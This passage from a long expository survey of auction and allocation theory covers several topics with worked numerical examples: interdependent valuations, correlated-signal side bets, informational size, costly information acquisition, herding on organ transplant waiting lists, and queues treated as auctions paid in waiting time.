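The impossibility also depends on when the payments are made. *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) shows that an efficient rule exists if participants can observe what the outcome turns out to be worth to them before payments are settled. In the example with s, the seller could give participant 2 the good whenever participant 1 reports more than 1, ask him later what it was worth, and pay her that amount. If s is 1.2, honesty earns her 1.4, which is more than the 1.2 the good is worth to her. If s is 0.8, she keeps the good, because the payment would be only 0.6. Participant 2 pays a fixed price of 2, which is what the goods he receives are worth on average, so the seller breaks even on average. His report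 doesn't affect his own payment, so he has no reason to lie but no strong reason to be honest either, and participant 1 might well pay him to exaggerate.

### One person who knows two things

So far, each participant's information has been a single number. But a driller may know both how much oil there is and how much it would cost her to extract it. In another of Dasgupta and Maskin's examples, two drillers want the same tract. Each has privately tested one half of it and knows her own drilling cost. The tract is worth the value of all its oil minus the winner's drilling cost, so the driller with the lower cost should always win.

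Suppose the first driller has found either 5 units of oil with a cost of 2, or 8 units with a cost of 5. In both cases the tract is worth 3 to her plus whatever oil is in the other half, so she will bid the same. If her rival's cost is 4, she should win in the first case and lose in the second, but no auction can produce both results. At best, an auction can base its outcome on her oil minus her cost, so finding more oil can help her beat a rival with a lower cost.

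*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2001) proves a much broader impossibility result, which also covers auctions of several different goods. Suppose a firm has private forecasts for two ways of dividing radio licences, A and B. Each point on its forecast for A adds 1 to its own profit and 1 to its rival's, while each point on its forecast for B adds 1 to its own profit only. The firm is indifferent between A and B whether its forecasts are 3 and 3 or 5 and 5. But raising both forecasts from 3 to 5 adds 4 to the total profit from A and only 2 to the total from B, so the best choice may change from B to A. The designer cannot detect this from the firm's own preferences.

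Efficiency is possible only if good news about A substitutes for good news about B at exactly the same rate for the firm as for everyone together. This holds when values are private and when information affects everyone equally, but otherwise only by coincidence. With one-dimensional signals, the corresponding condition is an inequality, so it can hold in many cases. Jehiel and Moldovanu also show that full efficiency can be impossible even if other people's information barely affects each person's value, though the loss is then presumably small.

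### Betting on what the others will report

Jehiel and Moldovanu assume that participants' signals are independent, which they call their most seriously restrictive assumption. But when two companies survey the same oil field, each company's results are evidence of what the other found, so their signals are correlated. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that a designer can use such correlation to get honest reports and take away all the information rents, the profits participants would otherwise earn from their private information.

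Suppose the car is worth either $100 or $60 to Ana, with equal probability, and likewise for Ben. These are private values, but they match 80 per cent of the time. In a second-price auction, someone with the lower value gains nothing. Someone with the higher value gains $40 if the other person has the lower one, which happens 20 per cent of the time, so their average gain is $8.

The co-op can add a side bet to the auction. Each person pays $10.67 if the other reports $100 and receives $2.67 if the other reports $60. Someone with the lower value thinks the other probably has it too, and on average breaks even on the bet. Someone with the higher value loses exactly $8 on average. Nobody's report affects their own bet, so reporting honestly is still the best choice. On average, the co-op collects $84, the car's full worth to whoever gets it, and neither resident gains anything.

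In theory this works however weak the correlation is. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Private Private Information in Second-Price Auction*, quote Preston McAfee and Philip Reny's conclusion that a tiny correlation "is enough to render private information valueless". But the bets grow as the correlation weakens. If the two values match only 51 per cent of the time, each person either pays about $500 or receives about $480 for a car worth at most $100.

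McLean and Postlewaite (2004), in *Informational Size and Efficient Auctions*, report the usual objections. People may be unable to pay such sums, and those who dislike risk would refuse even a bet that is fair on average. The designer also needs to know exactly what participants believe about each other. If the two values match 52 per cent of the time but the co-op uses the bets designed for 51 per cent, a resident with the higher value loses about $10 on average and would do better to stay away. Jehiel and Moldovanu add that Zvika Neeman showed the result can fail when signals have both private and common parts. Participants who expect to keep nothing also have no reason to pay for information.

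Independent signals keep one participant's report from helping to check another's, but Liu and colleagues show that they don't protect participants from all this if the seller controls what bidders learn. They study second-price auctions in which bidders don't know their own values and the seller sends each one a private signal, much as an advertising platform sends advertisers a score for each visitor.

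In one example, two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If they knew their values, the seller would get 1/3 on average and the bidders would gain 1/3 between them. Suppose instead that they don't know their values, and the seller sends each a signal between 1/2 and 1. The signals are independent of each other, but the higher one always goes to the bidder with the higher value, and given both signals, that bidder's value is on average equal to the lower one. Bidding their signals is then an equilibrium. The winner pays the lower bid, which equals the good's average value to the winner given the signals, so the seller gets the full 2/3 on average.

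This equilibrium may be fragile, because bidders can be indifferent between several bids. A slightly different set of signals gives each bidder a single best bid and still gives the seller nearly everything. The same independence limits how much a seller can help bidders, who can get nearly all of the gain only if they always value the good equally or at most one of them values it at all.

### How far one report can change the group's belief

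Large bets are unnecessary if no participant has much to gain from lying. McLean and Postlewaite call such participants informationally small. A participant's informational size measures how far their report can change the group's belief about the good, given everyone else's reports. More exactly, it is the smallest number ε such that a lie changes that belief by more than ε with probability at most ε. In *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility* (2002), which introduced the idea, McLean and Postlewaite found that the conflict between honesty and efficiency almost disappears when participants are informationally small enough.

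In one auction example, three drillers compete for a tract that is equally likely to hold a lot of oil or a little. Each has a private drilling cost and a test that is right with a known probability. The seller combines the reported test results, works out what the tract is worth to each driller, gives it to the one who values it most, and charges the second-highest value. She also pays a small reward to each driller whose reported result agrees with the majority.

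A driller whose test shows a lot of oil may want to report only a little, to lower the price. The table shows how large the reward must be to prevent this if the tract is worth 100 more with a lot of oil than with a little. The figures are for a driller who is sure to have the lowest cost, and so has the most to gain from underreporting.

| Accuracy of each test | Informational size | Average saving from lying | Chance of the reward, honest or lying | Smallest reward that works |
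| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 0.20 | 9.8 | 75% or 74% | 980 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 22.5 | 91% or 27% | 35 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 2.9 | 99% or 3% | 3.0 |
| 99.9% | 0.002 | 0.3 | 99.9% or 0.3% | 0.3 |

The drillers with the best tests know almost exactly what is in the ground, but they are informationally small because the other two know it too. If one of them lies, the others almost always outvote the lie. Drillers with 55 per cent tests have about the same informational size as those with 90 per cent tests, but they need a far larger reward because someone with a poor test can hardly guess what the majority will report. McLean and Postlewaite prove that the seller can make the rewards as small as they like if each participant's informational size is small enough compared with how much their signal tells them about the others' signals.

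Unlike the earlier rules, this one needs neither single crossing nor one-dimensional signals. It never fines anyone, so it can't ruin participants. But honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium, since the drillers could all report little oil, win the reward and buy the tract cheaply. Participants are also unlikely to be able to report everything they know in a form the seller can process. McLean and Postlewaite suggest that the seller could instead ask each participant to forecast the highest bid among the others, publish the forecasts, reward accurate ones and then hold an ordinary second-price auction.

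Informational size is zero when no participant has exclusive information. De Clippel and colleagues found that fairness and efficiency are always compatible in that case. If only one company has a well next to an oil tract, its informational size is very large. Its report alone could settle what everyone believes about the tract, so a small reward would not make it report honestly.

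## Spending to become better informed before an auction

The payment rules in the last section take participants' information as given, but participants often pay to acquire it. *Efficient Mechanisms with Information Acquisition* (Li, 2017) reports that a three-dimensional seismic survey of 50 square miles cost $1 million in 1990 and less than $100,000 in 2000. Companies used such surveys for 5 per cent of the wells they drilled in the Gulf of Mexico in 1989 and 80 per cent by 1996. *How Competition Shapes Information in Auctions* (Pernoud and Gleyze, 2024) reports that buyers of companies spend an average of 0.47 per cent of the deal's value on lawyers and accountants to examine the target. Some of this spending helps the good reach the right owner, but some only affects who profits.

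### Hearing about the harvest early

In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) distinguishes the value of information to the person who has it from its value to society as a whole. In his example, each person owns claims to 100 units of corn now and, next year, to 200 units if conditions are good (a 60 per cent chance) or 80 if they are bad. People can trade these claims in advance. A claim to one unit in a good year sells for 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit in a bad year sells for 0.5.

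Suppose one person secretly learns that next year will be good. He sells his 80 bad-year claims, which he knows are worthless, for 40 units of today's corn, and uses the corn to buy 133 more good-year claims. He will have 333 units next year instead of 200, and his neighbours will have 133 fewer between them. If everyone heard the news at once, nobody would buy the bad-year claims, and each person would have 200 units, the same as without the news. The community should therefore pay nothing for the news, although any one member would pay a lot to be the only one to hear it.

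News is useful to the community if it changes what people produce. In Hirshleifer's example, each person can also give up one unit today to grow an extra 2.5 units next year, but only for a good year or only for a bad one. At the prices above, everyone prepares for a bad year. Public news of a good year would make them all switch, and each would have 202.5 units instead of 200. Someone who hears the news privately has no reason to switch, because he can still sell bad-year claims for more than good-year ones. He may publicise the news after buying good-year claims, since he profits when their price rises, and this would help the others switch to preparing for a good year.

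### Paying to know the same thing

The same waste can occur before an auction. Suppose two bidders compete in a first-price auction for the earlier oil tract, which is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. Neither knows its worth, but before bidding, each can pay 1/12 for a survey that reveals it exactly. Each sees whether the other has bought a survey, but not the results.

If only one bidder buys a survey, that bidder earns the information rent of 1/6, as before, and the other breaks even. If both or neither buy one, competition reduces their average earnings from the auction to zero.

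A survey therefore pays only if the rival doesn't have one. If the rival buys one with probability q, a survey earns (1 − q)/6 on average. This equals its cost when q is 1/2, so there is an equilibrium in which each bidder buys a survey with probability 1/2. Together they spend 1/12 on average. All of it is wasted, because the tract always sells and is worth the same to whoever gets it. (Real surveys also help the winner decide whether to drill, so they are not pure waste.)

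The seller bears the whole cost of the surveys. Half the time exactly one bidder is informed and earns 1/6, so the bidders together earn 1/12 on average from the auction, which just covers their surveys. The seller gets 5/12 instead of 1/2. In other equilibria, one bidder always buys a survey and the other never does. Total spending on surveys is still 1/12, but the informed bidder keeps a profit of 1/12 and the seller gets only 1/3.

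Making surveys cheaper can increase the waste. If a survey costs c, each bidder buys one with probability 1 − 6c, so the two bidders spend 2c(1 − 6c) in total on average. This is largest when c is 1/12. Total spending is lower at higher prices because bidders buy fewer surveys, and at lower prices because each survey costs less.

The payment rule also affects how much bidders spend on information. In the second-price equilibrium that Abraham and colleagues select, a bidder who alone knows the tract's value keeps its full value, 1/2 on average. Each bidder then buys a survey with probability 5/6, and average spending per bidder rises by two-thirds, to 5/36.

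A bidder who buys a survey also benefits if the rival knows about it. Suppose a bidder buys one secretly, and the rival bids 1/2 because she expects nobody to buy one. The informed bidder can bid slightly more than 1/2 whenever the tract is worth more than that, but this earns only 1/8 on average. A rival who knew about the survey would bid less, for fear of the winner's curse.

### When learning improves the match

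With private values, learning can help the good reach the person who wants it more. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction have independent values, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and neither knows their own. Both bid 1/2, and the good is worth 1/2 on average to whoever gets it. If one of them learns her value, she wins when it is above 1/2 and pays 1/2, for an average gain of 1/8. The good's average worth to its owner rises by the same amount, to 5/8. If her rival then learns his value, his average gain and the good's average worth both rise by 1/24.

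When learning costs 1/12, the best outcome is for exactly one bidder to learn, and this is an equilibrium. If the bidders can't coordinate, they may end up in another equilibrium, where each learns with probability 1/2. The total gain after costs is then 0.521, compared with 0.542 in the best outcome and 0.5 if no one learns.

*Information Acquisition in Interdependent Value Auctions* (Bergemann, Shi and Välimäki, 2008) builds on a result from Bergemann and Välimäki (2002). It studies auctions that allocate efficiently and charge the generalised Vickrey payment. Each bidder's value is their own signal plus some fraction of every other bidder's signal. Bidders have the right incentive to learn when that fraction is zero, which is the case of private values. They learn too much when it is positive and too little when it is negative.

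The table applies their formulas to two bidders whose signals are equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. By paying, a bidder learns their own signal.

| Fraction of the rival's signal | Gain to the only bidder who learns | Rise in the good's average worth to its owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1/2 | 1/8 | 3/16 |
| 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 0 |

The learner's gain is the same whatever the fraction, because her payment is fixed once she wins and she keeps the full benefit of any further good news. But if the fraction is 1/2, her rival would have received half of that benefit if he had won instead, so moving the good to her adds only half as much to the total as to her own gain. With that fraction and a learning cost of 1/12, one bidder will learn, although the total would be higher if nobody did. The fraction is negative if good news for one bidder is bad news for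 the other, as when a patent may turn out to suit only one firm's technology. With a fraction of −1/2 and a learning cost of 1/6, nobody learns, although the total would be higher if one bidder did.

Positive interdependence can also lead to too little learning. In the last section's three-bidder example, the third bidder's signal could determine which of the other two should win. He would gain nothing from learning it in those cases, so he may not learn enough. Bergemann and colleagues also describe two bidders whose signals range from −5 to 1, and who each value the good at their own signal plus half the other's. If only one of them learns, the good never appears worth having, because the other's signal is −2 on average. Learning alone is therefore useless, and both may stay uninformed even if it would be better for both to learn.

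*Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning* (Ozbek, 2025) finds that, when values are private, a seller who wants revenue should also choose the rule that gives bidders the right incentives to learn. She can collect some of the bidders' gains through fees they pay before learning. This requires that she can check what bidders do to learn. *Auction Design with Private Priors and Costly Learning* (Ozbek, 2026) shows that if bidders also start with private estimates of their values, she may earn more by sometimes giving the good to someone who values it less than another bidder does.

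### How the auction format affects learning

The first-price and second-price auctions give equal and efficient incentives to learn when values are private and independent, as Mark Stegeman showed in 1996. Persico (2000), in *Information Acquisition in Auctions*, shows that the first-price auction gives a stronger incentive when signals are affiliated. If a bidder overestimates the good in a second-price auction, her rivals' bids will probably be low, and that limits what she pays. In a first-price auction, she pays for her whole mistake, so accuracy is worth more to her. (The tract example gave the opposite ranking because its bidders can see who has bought a survey and may end up unequally informed.)

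In *Information Acquisition in Auctions*, Hernando-Veciana assumes that rivals can see whether a bidder has gathered information. He finds that a sealed second-price auction encourages more learning about the common part of a good's value than an open ascending auction does, and less about the private part. Learning about the common part tends to be wasteful, so this favours the open auction.

Open auctions can also help people decide when to pay for information. Suppose the co-op's car is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to Ana, and finding out its value costs her $5. If she knew the price, she would pay to find out only if it was between about $32 and $68. At a lower price she should buy the car without finding out, and at a higher price she should not buy it. In a sealed-bid auction, she has to decide whether to pay for the information without knowing what price she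 will face. In an ascending auction, she can see how strong the competition is before deciding. *On the virtues of the ascending price auction* (Compte and Jehiel, 2000) shows that with private values and one bidder who can learn at any time, the ascending auction produces a higher total gain than the sealed second-price auction. It also raises more revenue if there are enough bidders.

A descending auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it, protects bidders from wasted spending better than an ascending auction does. Ana can wait until the price is low enough to make an inspection worthwhile, then buy the car immediately if she likes it. *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (2016) argues that the ascending auction still leaves bidders at risk of paying for an inspection and then facing a price that is too high.

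### Checking the competition first

Bidders can also pay to learn about their rivals. Before the 1994 US auction of radio licences, the telephone company GTE studied which competitors were likely to bid for each licence, then concentrated on the licences it thought it could win. The Los Angeles licence sold for only $26 per resident, while the less profitable Chicago licence sold for $31. Pernoud and Gleyze suggest that the main Californian telephone company may have deterred its rivals from competing in Los Angeles.

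In one model, bidders with private values take part in a second-price auction. Each can first learn something about the highest value among their rivals, and then decide how much to learn about their own. This order saves money because bidders buy less information. Suppose there are two bidders and ten equally likely values, and we measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A bidder who learns their own value outright needs 3.32 bits. They could instead use 1 bit to learn whether their rival's value is in the top or bottom half, and another to learn which half their own is in. They then need their exact value only if both are in the same half, so the average total is 3.16 bits. With a hundred possible values, the totals are 6.64 and 4.82 bits.

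When information is cheap, the good still goes to the person who values it most, but with at least three bidders the seller earns less than if everyone knew their own value. Suppose one bidder's value is above $50, and the other two have values equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50. If the two losers knew their values, the price, which is the higher of their bids, would average about $33. If each knows only that their value is below $50, they both bid $25, so the price is $25. With just one loser, the price averages $25 in both cases.

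The seller's loss doesn't disappear as information becomes almost free. A bidder who knows she will lose gains nothing by learning exactly how much she would be willing to pay, so even a tiny cost will stop her from doing so. In one of Pernoud and Gleyze's simulations, the seller loses about as much as she would by replacing an auction among fully informed bidders with a posted price and a lottery.

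To remedy this, Pernoud and Gleyze suggest making it less certain who will compete. The seller can announce that she may ignore the bid of one randomly chosen participant. A bidder with a strong rival then has some chance of winning, and so a reason to learn how much the good is worth to her. If information is cheap enough, even a small chance of exclusion will work, though the good will occasionally go to the wrong person. Pernoud and Gleyze think this may help explain why sellers of companies often make bidders keep their participation secret.

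### Using chance to discourage learning

Randomness can also have the opposite effect if it makes the outcome depend less on what bidders know. In the table's example where each bidder's value includes half of the rival's signal and learning costs 1/12, one bidder learns, because doing so earns her 1/8. If the seller instead gives the good away by coin toss with probability above one third, and otherwise uses the efficient auction, learning earns less than 1/12, so nobody pays for it. The total gain rises from 0.729 to 0.75. The coin toss does no harm, because when nobody has learned, the auction has no useful information either.

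Discouraging learning generally involves a trade-off, because bidders can choose how precisely to learn, and some of what they learn is useful. Li finds that the best rule uses randomness where a little more learning would improve bidders' estimates most. The seller should never withhold the good, since giving it away at random discourages learning just as well. In some cases the seller can get the same effect by allowing only certain bids, such as multiples of $1,000. Bidders with similar estimates then bid the same amount, and a tie-break decides between them, so a slightly better estimate is worth less.

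This is unnecessary if bidders' values depend little on each other's signals, or if there are many bidders, because each has little to gain from learning too much. Li also gives an example in which treating identical bidders differently produces a larger total gain than any rule that treats them alike, because encouraging one bidder to learn discourages the others from doing so and saves them the expense.

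### When learning is cheaper for some

People who can learn cheaply have an advantage even if everyone faces the same rules. Ozbek (2026) studies bidders who have different, privately known costs of learning. If two bidders start with the same beliefs about the good's value, the one with lower costs learns and gains at least as much as the other. Suppose the seller asks two bidders to carry out a survey that would cost the first $8 million and the second $2 million. The second could claim to have the higher cost, get the same terms as the first and spend $6 million less. Any rule that leaves nobody a reason to lie must therefore make the second bidder at least $6 million better off than the first. This holds even if the seller controls who learns what. Sellers of companies have some of this control. In the 2024 sale of AssetMark, a financial company, the five bidders who reached the second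 round got access to a detailed data room.

When the tract is worth the same to both bidders, a bidder who can get information more cheaply profits at the seller's expense. Suppose a survey costs one bidder almost nothing but costs the other 1/5, which is more than the survey could earn that bidder. Only the first bidder buys a survey. That bidder gains about 1/6, the other gains nothing, and the seller gets 1/3. Making the survey nearly free for both would not help the disadvantaged bidder, because both would then bid the tract's full worth and the extra 1/6 would go to the seller.

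With private values, the person who learns creates the gain. In the second-price example with two bidders, the rival who doesn't learn also gains 1/8, because he gets the good cheaply when the learner's value is low. If a third bidder can't afford to learn either, the two uninformed bidders push the price up to 1/2 and gain nothing, which leaves them no worse off than if nobody had learned. The learner still gains 1/8 before paying for the information.

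## Waiting lists and queues

People on a waiting list can learn about a good from the refusals of those ahead of them, without paying for a survey. A transplant service offers a donated kidney to the first patient on its list, then to the second if the first refuses, and so on. The tenth patient to get the offer therefore knows that nine others turned the kidney down, and may conclude that something is wrong with it.

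### How refusals add up

Suppose an item is equally likely to be good or bad. Accepting it makes a person better off by 1 if it is good and worse off by 1 if it is bad. Each person on the list has a private signal that is right two times in three, and can see how many people ahead of them refused the item. Anyone who is undecided follows their own signal.

The first person accepts if her signal is good. If she refuses, the second person knows that her signal was bad. If his is good, the two signals cancel out, so he is undecided and accepts. If he refuses as well, the third person knows that both signals were bad. Even if her own is good, the item has only a one in three chance of being good, so she refuses regardless of her signal. The fourth person learns nothing new from her refusal, so he and everyone after him also refuse, which economists call herding.

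A good item therefore goes to waste whenever the first two people both have misleading signals, which happens to 1 good item in 9. A longer list doesn't help, even if it has a hundred people whose signals together would almost certainly show that the item is good.

The service could hide the refusals or pass on the signals behind them. The table shows what would happen in each case on a list of ten people.

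| What people learn about those ahead | Good items accepted | Bad items accepted | Average gain per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| That they refused | 89% | 56% | 0.17 |
| Nothing | 100% | 98% | 0.01 |
| Their signals | 98% | 65% | 0.17 |

If the service hides the refusals, somebody nearly always has a good signal and accepts, whether or not the item is good. Almost nothing is wasted, but the recipients hardly gain on average. If people can see the earlier signals, later good ones can outweigh the two bad ones at the start. The extra items accepted this way are as likely to be bad as good, so in this example they raise the number of recipients but not the average gain.

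A refusal is weaker evidence of poor quality if people have other reasons to refuse. Suppose half the people are unavailable when their turn comes, and everyone knows this. It then takes four refusals to start a herd, but 1 in 5 good items still goes to waste because so many people can't take them. If people wrongly think that every refusal was because of quality, the herd starts after two refusals and 4 in 9 good items go to waste.

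It is easy to overestimate how many times a kidney has been deliberately refused in the United States. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) explains that transplant programmes can set filters that decline offers automatically. A kidney that has reached the fiftieth place on the waiting list may therefore have been deliberately refused far fewer than 49 times.

Sometimes the provider lacks information. *Childcare Waitlists* (2026) studies lists that include "phantom" families, who no longer want a place. If one offer in four succeeds, the centre needs four offers on average to fill a place. If families also become less likely to accept the longer they wait, the average wait gets shorter but more places stand empty, so a short wait can be a sign of a badly kept list.

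### Evidence from organ lists

Juanjuan Zhang (2010), in *The Sound of Silence*, found strong evidence that kidney patients learn from refusals by patients ahead of them in the queue. The data cover 9,384 decisions by 338 patients with blood type A, all served by one large organ organisation in Texas. Patients accepted only 2.9 per cent of offers. On average, a kidney went to the 34th patient on its list, who had already turned down 15 others.

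The data included both kidneys from 58 donors, and the two kidneys in a pair were often accepted at very different positions on the waiting list. The one accepted earlier went to the 30th patient on average, and the other to the 45th. This is limited evidence that patients' decisions depended on one another, because sorting each pair by which kidney was accepted first would produce a gap even if every patient decided independently.

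The statistical estimates are better evidence. After adjusting for the recorded facts about the patient and the kidney, including how long the kidney had been on ice, Zhang found that each earlier refusal lowered the odds of acceptance by about 1.4 per cent, so after 33 refusals the odds are 37 per cent lower.

Doval, Echenique and colleagues (2024), in *Social Learning in Lung Transplant Decision*, found a larger effect for lungs. They studied 32,786 offers of lungs from 548 donors, made by one large American organisation in 2019 and 2020. For 258 of the donors (47 per cent), every matched patient refused the lungs, even though there were more than twice as many patients as donors.

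Lung patients and their doctors answer an organ offer in two stages. They first have an hour to say whether they are interested, and more than 95 per cent of answers were yes. Those who said yes later make a final decision, knowing the patient's place in the order. That place had no significant effect on the first answer, but each step down the order lowered the odds of a final yes by about 5 per cent, and ten steps lowered them by 42 per cent.

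These estimates could arise even if nobody learned from refusals. If doctors can see a defect that the researchers' data don't record, patients will refuse that organ more often at every stage, so it will be offered further down the list. Zhang tested a model in which all patients have such information and found that the learning model fitted the data better. Doval and colleagues control for many facts about the donor, but that alone can't rule out a hidden defect. The first-stage answers don't rule one out either, because they seem to depend mostly on whether the patient is available.

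Both studies simulate other policies. Zhang finds that patients would have used kidneys much more efficiently if they had known the reasons for earlier refusals. For example, a patient might refuse a kidney despite a good signal about its quality because the tissue match is poor, and the next patient would benefit from knowing this.

Doval and colleagues find the same trade-off for lungs as in the table above. If patients didn't know their place in the queue, they would accept more lungs, but the recipients would gain less on average and the process would be slower. Sharing earlier patients' signals gives the highest average gain and the fastest process. They also simulate offering each lung first to the patients most likely to accept it. Patients then accept lungs sooner, but they accept fewer of them, because a refusal by someone who should have wanted the lung is an especially bad sign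 about its quality.

It is still unclear how much waste learning causes. A 2020 study by De Mel and others, cited by Doval and colleagues, found that ending learning between transplant centres would not significantly reduce the number of discarded kidneys. Medical studies mostly find that organs accepted late do no worse after adjusting for transplant centre, but these studies leave out organs that nobody accepted. Some doctors have asked for a randomised trial in which some centres would not see their patients' places on the list.

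### Serving as many people as possible without payments

Someone running a vaccination programme may want more people to accept a vaccine than would choose to on their own evidence. In *Allocating Common-Value Goods*, revised in November 2026, Hiroto Sato and Ryo Shirakawa find the best rule for such a planner when payments aren't allowed. The items are either all good or all bad, with equal probability, and there are enough for everyone. The gains and losses are 1, as before. Each participant's belief is the probability, given their own evidence, that the items are good. The planner asks participants for their beliefs and decides who gets an item.

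Suppose the planner used only Ana's own report to decide whether she gets an item. If she thought the items were probably good, she would make the report that gave her the highest chance of getting one, and otherwise the report that gave her the lowest. The planner couldn't tell a belief of 0.51 from one of 0.99, and would do no better than by letting everyone choose for themselves.

The planner can do better by making Ana's outcome depend on what the others report. An offer such as "you get an item only if the others' evidence is at least this strong" is worth different amounts to people with different beliefs, so they will choose different offers. Sato and Shirakawa prove that a rule of this kind is always among the best. It divides beliefs into ranges and sets, for each range, how strong the others' evidence must be and the chance of getting an item once it is that strong. The strength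 of the evidence is how many times more likely the others' reports would be if the items were good than if they were bad.

The simplest example has two participants, Ana and Ben, whose beliefs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best rule treats Ana as follows, and Ben the same way.

| Ana's belief | When she gets an item |
| --- | --- |
| Below 3/8 | Never |
| 3/8 to 3/4 | If Ben's belief is at least 1/4 |
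| Above 3/4 | If the two beliefs add up to at least 1 |

The last condition holds exactly when the combined evidence suggests that the items are good. Under this rule, each participant gets an item 52.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if participants chose for themselves or if the planner gave out items only when the combined evidence was favourable.

The extra items go to people in the middle range who would refuse if they knew more. If Ana's belief is 0.4 and Ben's is 0.3, she gets an item that has only a 22 per cent chance of being good. She accepts because she knows only that Ben's belief is at least 1/4, and on average that makes the item likely enough to be good. Sato and Shirakawa show that if the rule must leave her content even after she learns Ben's report, the planner can do no better than follow the combined evidence.

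### Why the pessimists get nothing

Suppose Ana thinks the items have a 20 per cent chance of being good and Ben thinks the chance is 90 per cent. Their combined evidence gives a 69 per cent chance, so Ana would want an item if she knew this. The planner also wants her to have one, but she does not get one under the rule.

The planner could offer pessimists an item on the condition that Ben's belief is at least 0.8. Someone with a belief of 0.2 would accept. So would someone with a belief of 0.4, because any item she got would almost certainly be good. But her chance of getting one would fall from 71 to 17 per cent. By my arithmetic, the offer would be a net loss.

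It would serve pessimists, raising each participant's chance of getting an item by 3.2 percentage points, but it would also draw people out of the middle range, lowering that chance by 5.5 points.

Sato and Shirakawa prove that when beliefs can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best rule excludes the most pessimistic participants. This rule is harsh on people who start out distrustful, since they get nothing even when everyone's combined evidence would have persuaded them.

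The planner can bring some of them back by attaching a burden to their offer, such as a long wait. Suppose this burden is 0.5 whenever the offer delivers an item. A more optimistic person thinks Ben's belief is more likely to be high, so she expects to bear the burden more often, and fewer people leave the middle range. The offer now raises each participant's chance of an item by about half a percentage point overall. If the planner could pay participants as well as charge them, everyone could get an item at no average cost to the planner. The payments would depend on the others' reports, much like the side bets in the car auction.

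On a list, the planner may control only who sees earlier choices. Sato and Shirakawa show that no way of choosing who sees them can beat their best rule. Sometimes the best rule is to let everyone decide on their own evidence, which the planner can do by hiding all earlier choices. This happens when many people are only slightly optimistic, because they would accept if left alone but a little bad news would put them off. (Formally, the density f of beliefs must not decrease from 0 to 1/2, its logarithm must be concave above 1/2, and the integral of (1 − s)f(s) from 1/2 to 1 must be at least f(1/2)/4.) Hiding all earlier choices is not best when beliefs are evenly spread, as in the example with Ana and Ben.

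### When better-informed buyers make trade worse

Hiding earlier choices works less well when a single item passes down a list, because anyone offered the item can infer that everyone ahead refused it. Even someone who doesn't know her place on the list should expect to be offered more bad items than good ones, like uninformed applicants in a share lottery.

Akkar (2025), in *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets*, studies this problem for a seller who visits buyers in random order until one accepts a fixed price. No buyer knows how many have already refused. Suppose there are two buyers whose signals are right two times in three, with the same gains and losses as before. Suppose also that each buyer about to refuse gets a second test, which is right three times in four, and accepts if the result is favourable.

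This test would raise the average gain from 0.17 to 0.21 if there were only one buyer, but with two buyers it lowers the gain to 0.12. Good items sell 99 per cent of the time instead of 89, but bad items sell 75 per cent of the time instead of 56, because they have two chances to find a buyer who changes her mind. If the second test goes to buyers who are about to accept, the average gain rises to 0.30, even though fewer items sell.

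Akkar proves this more generally. Extra information raises the total gain if it turns acceptances into refusals. It lowers the total gain if it turns refusals into acceptances, unless buyers would be right to accept even if everyone else had refused. Unless some signals can be almost conclusive, adding enough buyers also pushes the total gain down towards what it would be if nobody had any information. The list of ten with hidden refusals shows this effect.

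### Queues as auctions paid in time

A waiting list usually requires little effort while people wait, but a queue takes up their time. Suppose a food pantry opens at noon with one parcel, and two people want it. The longest each would wait for it is equally likely to be any number of minutes from 0 to 100. This is the co-op's sealed-bid auction with minutes instead of dollars. Each person arrives early by half the longest wait they would accept, and the parcel goes to whoever wants it more.

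Unlike a payment, the minutes spent waiting go to nobody. The winner values the parcel at 67 minutes on average and waits an average of 33, for a net gain of about 33. A lottery would give the parcel to someone who values it at 50 on average, with no waiting, so the net gain would be 50. Che (2026) notes in the survey *Dynamic Market Design* that a planner who cares about participants' welfare may therefore prefer to allocate at random.

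A queue does better than a lottery if a few people want the good far more than everyone else. Suppose people would wait 30 minutes for it on average, but one in nine would wait more than an hour and one in a hundred more than four and a half hours. The average recipient's net gain can then be 40 minutes with a queue, compared with 30 with a lottery.

Hirsch and Tang (2025), in *Cued to Queue*, ask what happens if people hear news about the length of the line. Suppose three people want two parcels, with values from 0 to 100 minutes as in the first example. Someone who values a parcel at 80 minutes joins 31 minutes before noon, and the pantry unexpectedly announces it. The other two now know that they are competing for one parcel. If they value it at 70 and 76 minutes, they would want to have joined 35 and 38 minutes before noon. Those times have passed, so both rush to the line at once. Chance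 decides who gets there first, and the person who values the parcel less may get it.

Hirsch and Tang call it "sudden bad news" when people learn that the line is longer than they had thought at any earlier point. They prove that whenever this can happen, the goods sometimes go to the wrong people. It can happen if the pantry announces the line's length at a set time, when the line reaches a certain length, or each time somebody joins.

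But a rush can also reduce waiting. Hirsch and Tang show that which effect is larger depends on the hazard rate of people's values, the rate at which those still willing to wait drop out as the required wait rises. News that can cause a rush raises the total net gain if this rate increases with the wait, as it does when values are evenly spread. The news lowers the total if the rate falls, as when a few people have very high values.

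If traveling to the line also takes time or money, people may make wasted trips, or stay home when parcels are left. When the hazard rate falls, the best policy is to announce only that the line is full, which avoids wasted trips without starting a rush.

Hirsch and Tang assume that everyone hears the news at the same time. Suppose instead that there is one parcel, which Ana values at 80 minutes, and only she hears that Ben plans to arrive 15 minutes early. She can then arrive 16 minutes early instead of 40. Nobody loses the 24 minutes she saves, whereas the $24 she saved by glimpsing his bid in the car auction came from the co-op. But as with the car, such news can let her take a parcel that Ben values more than she does.

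### Knowing which line to join

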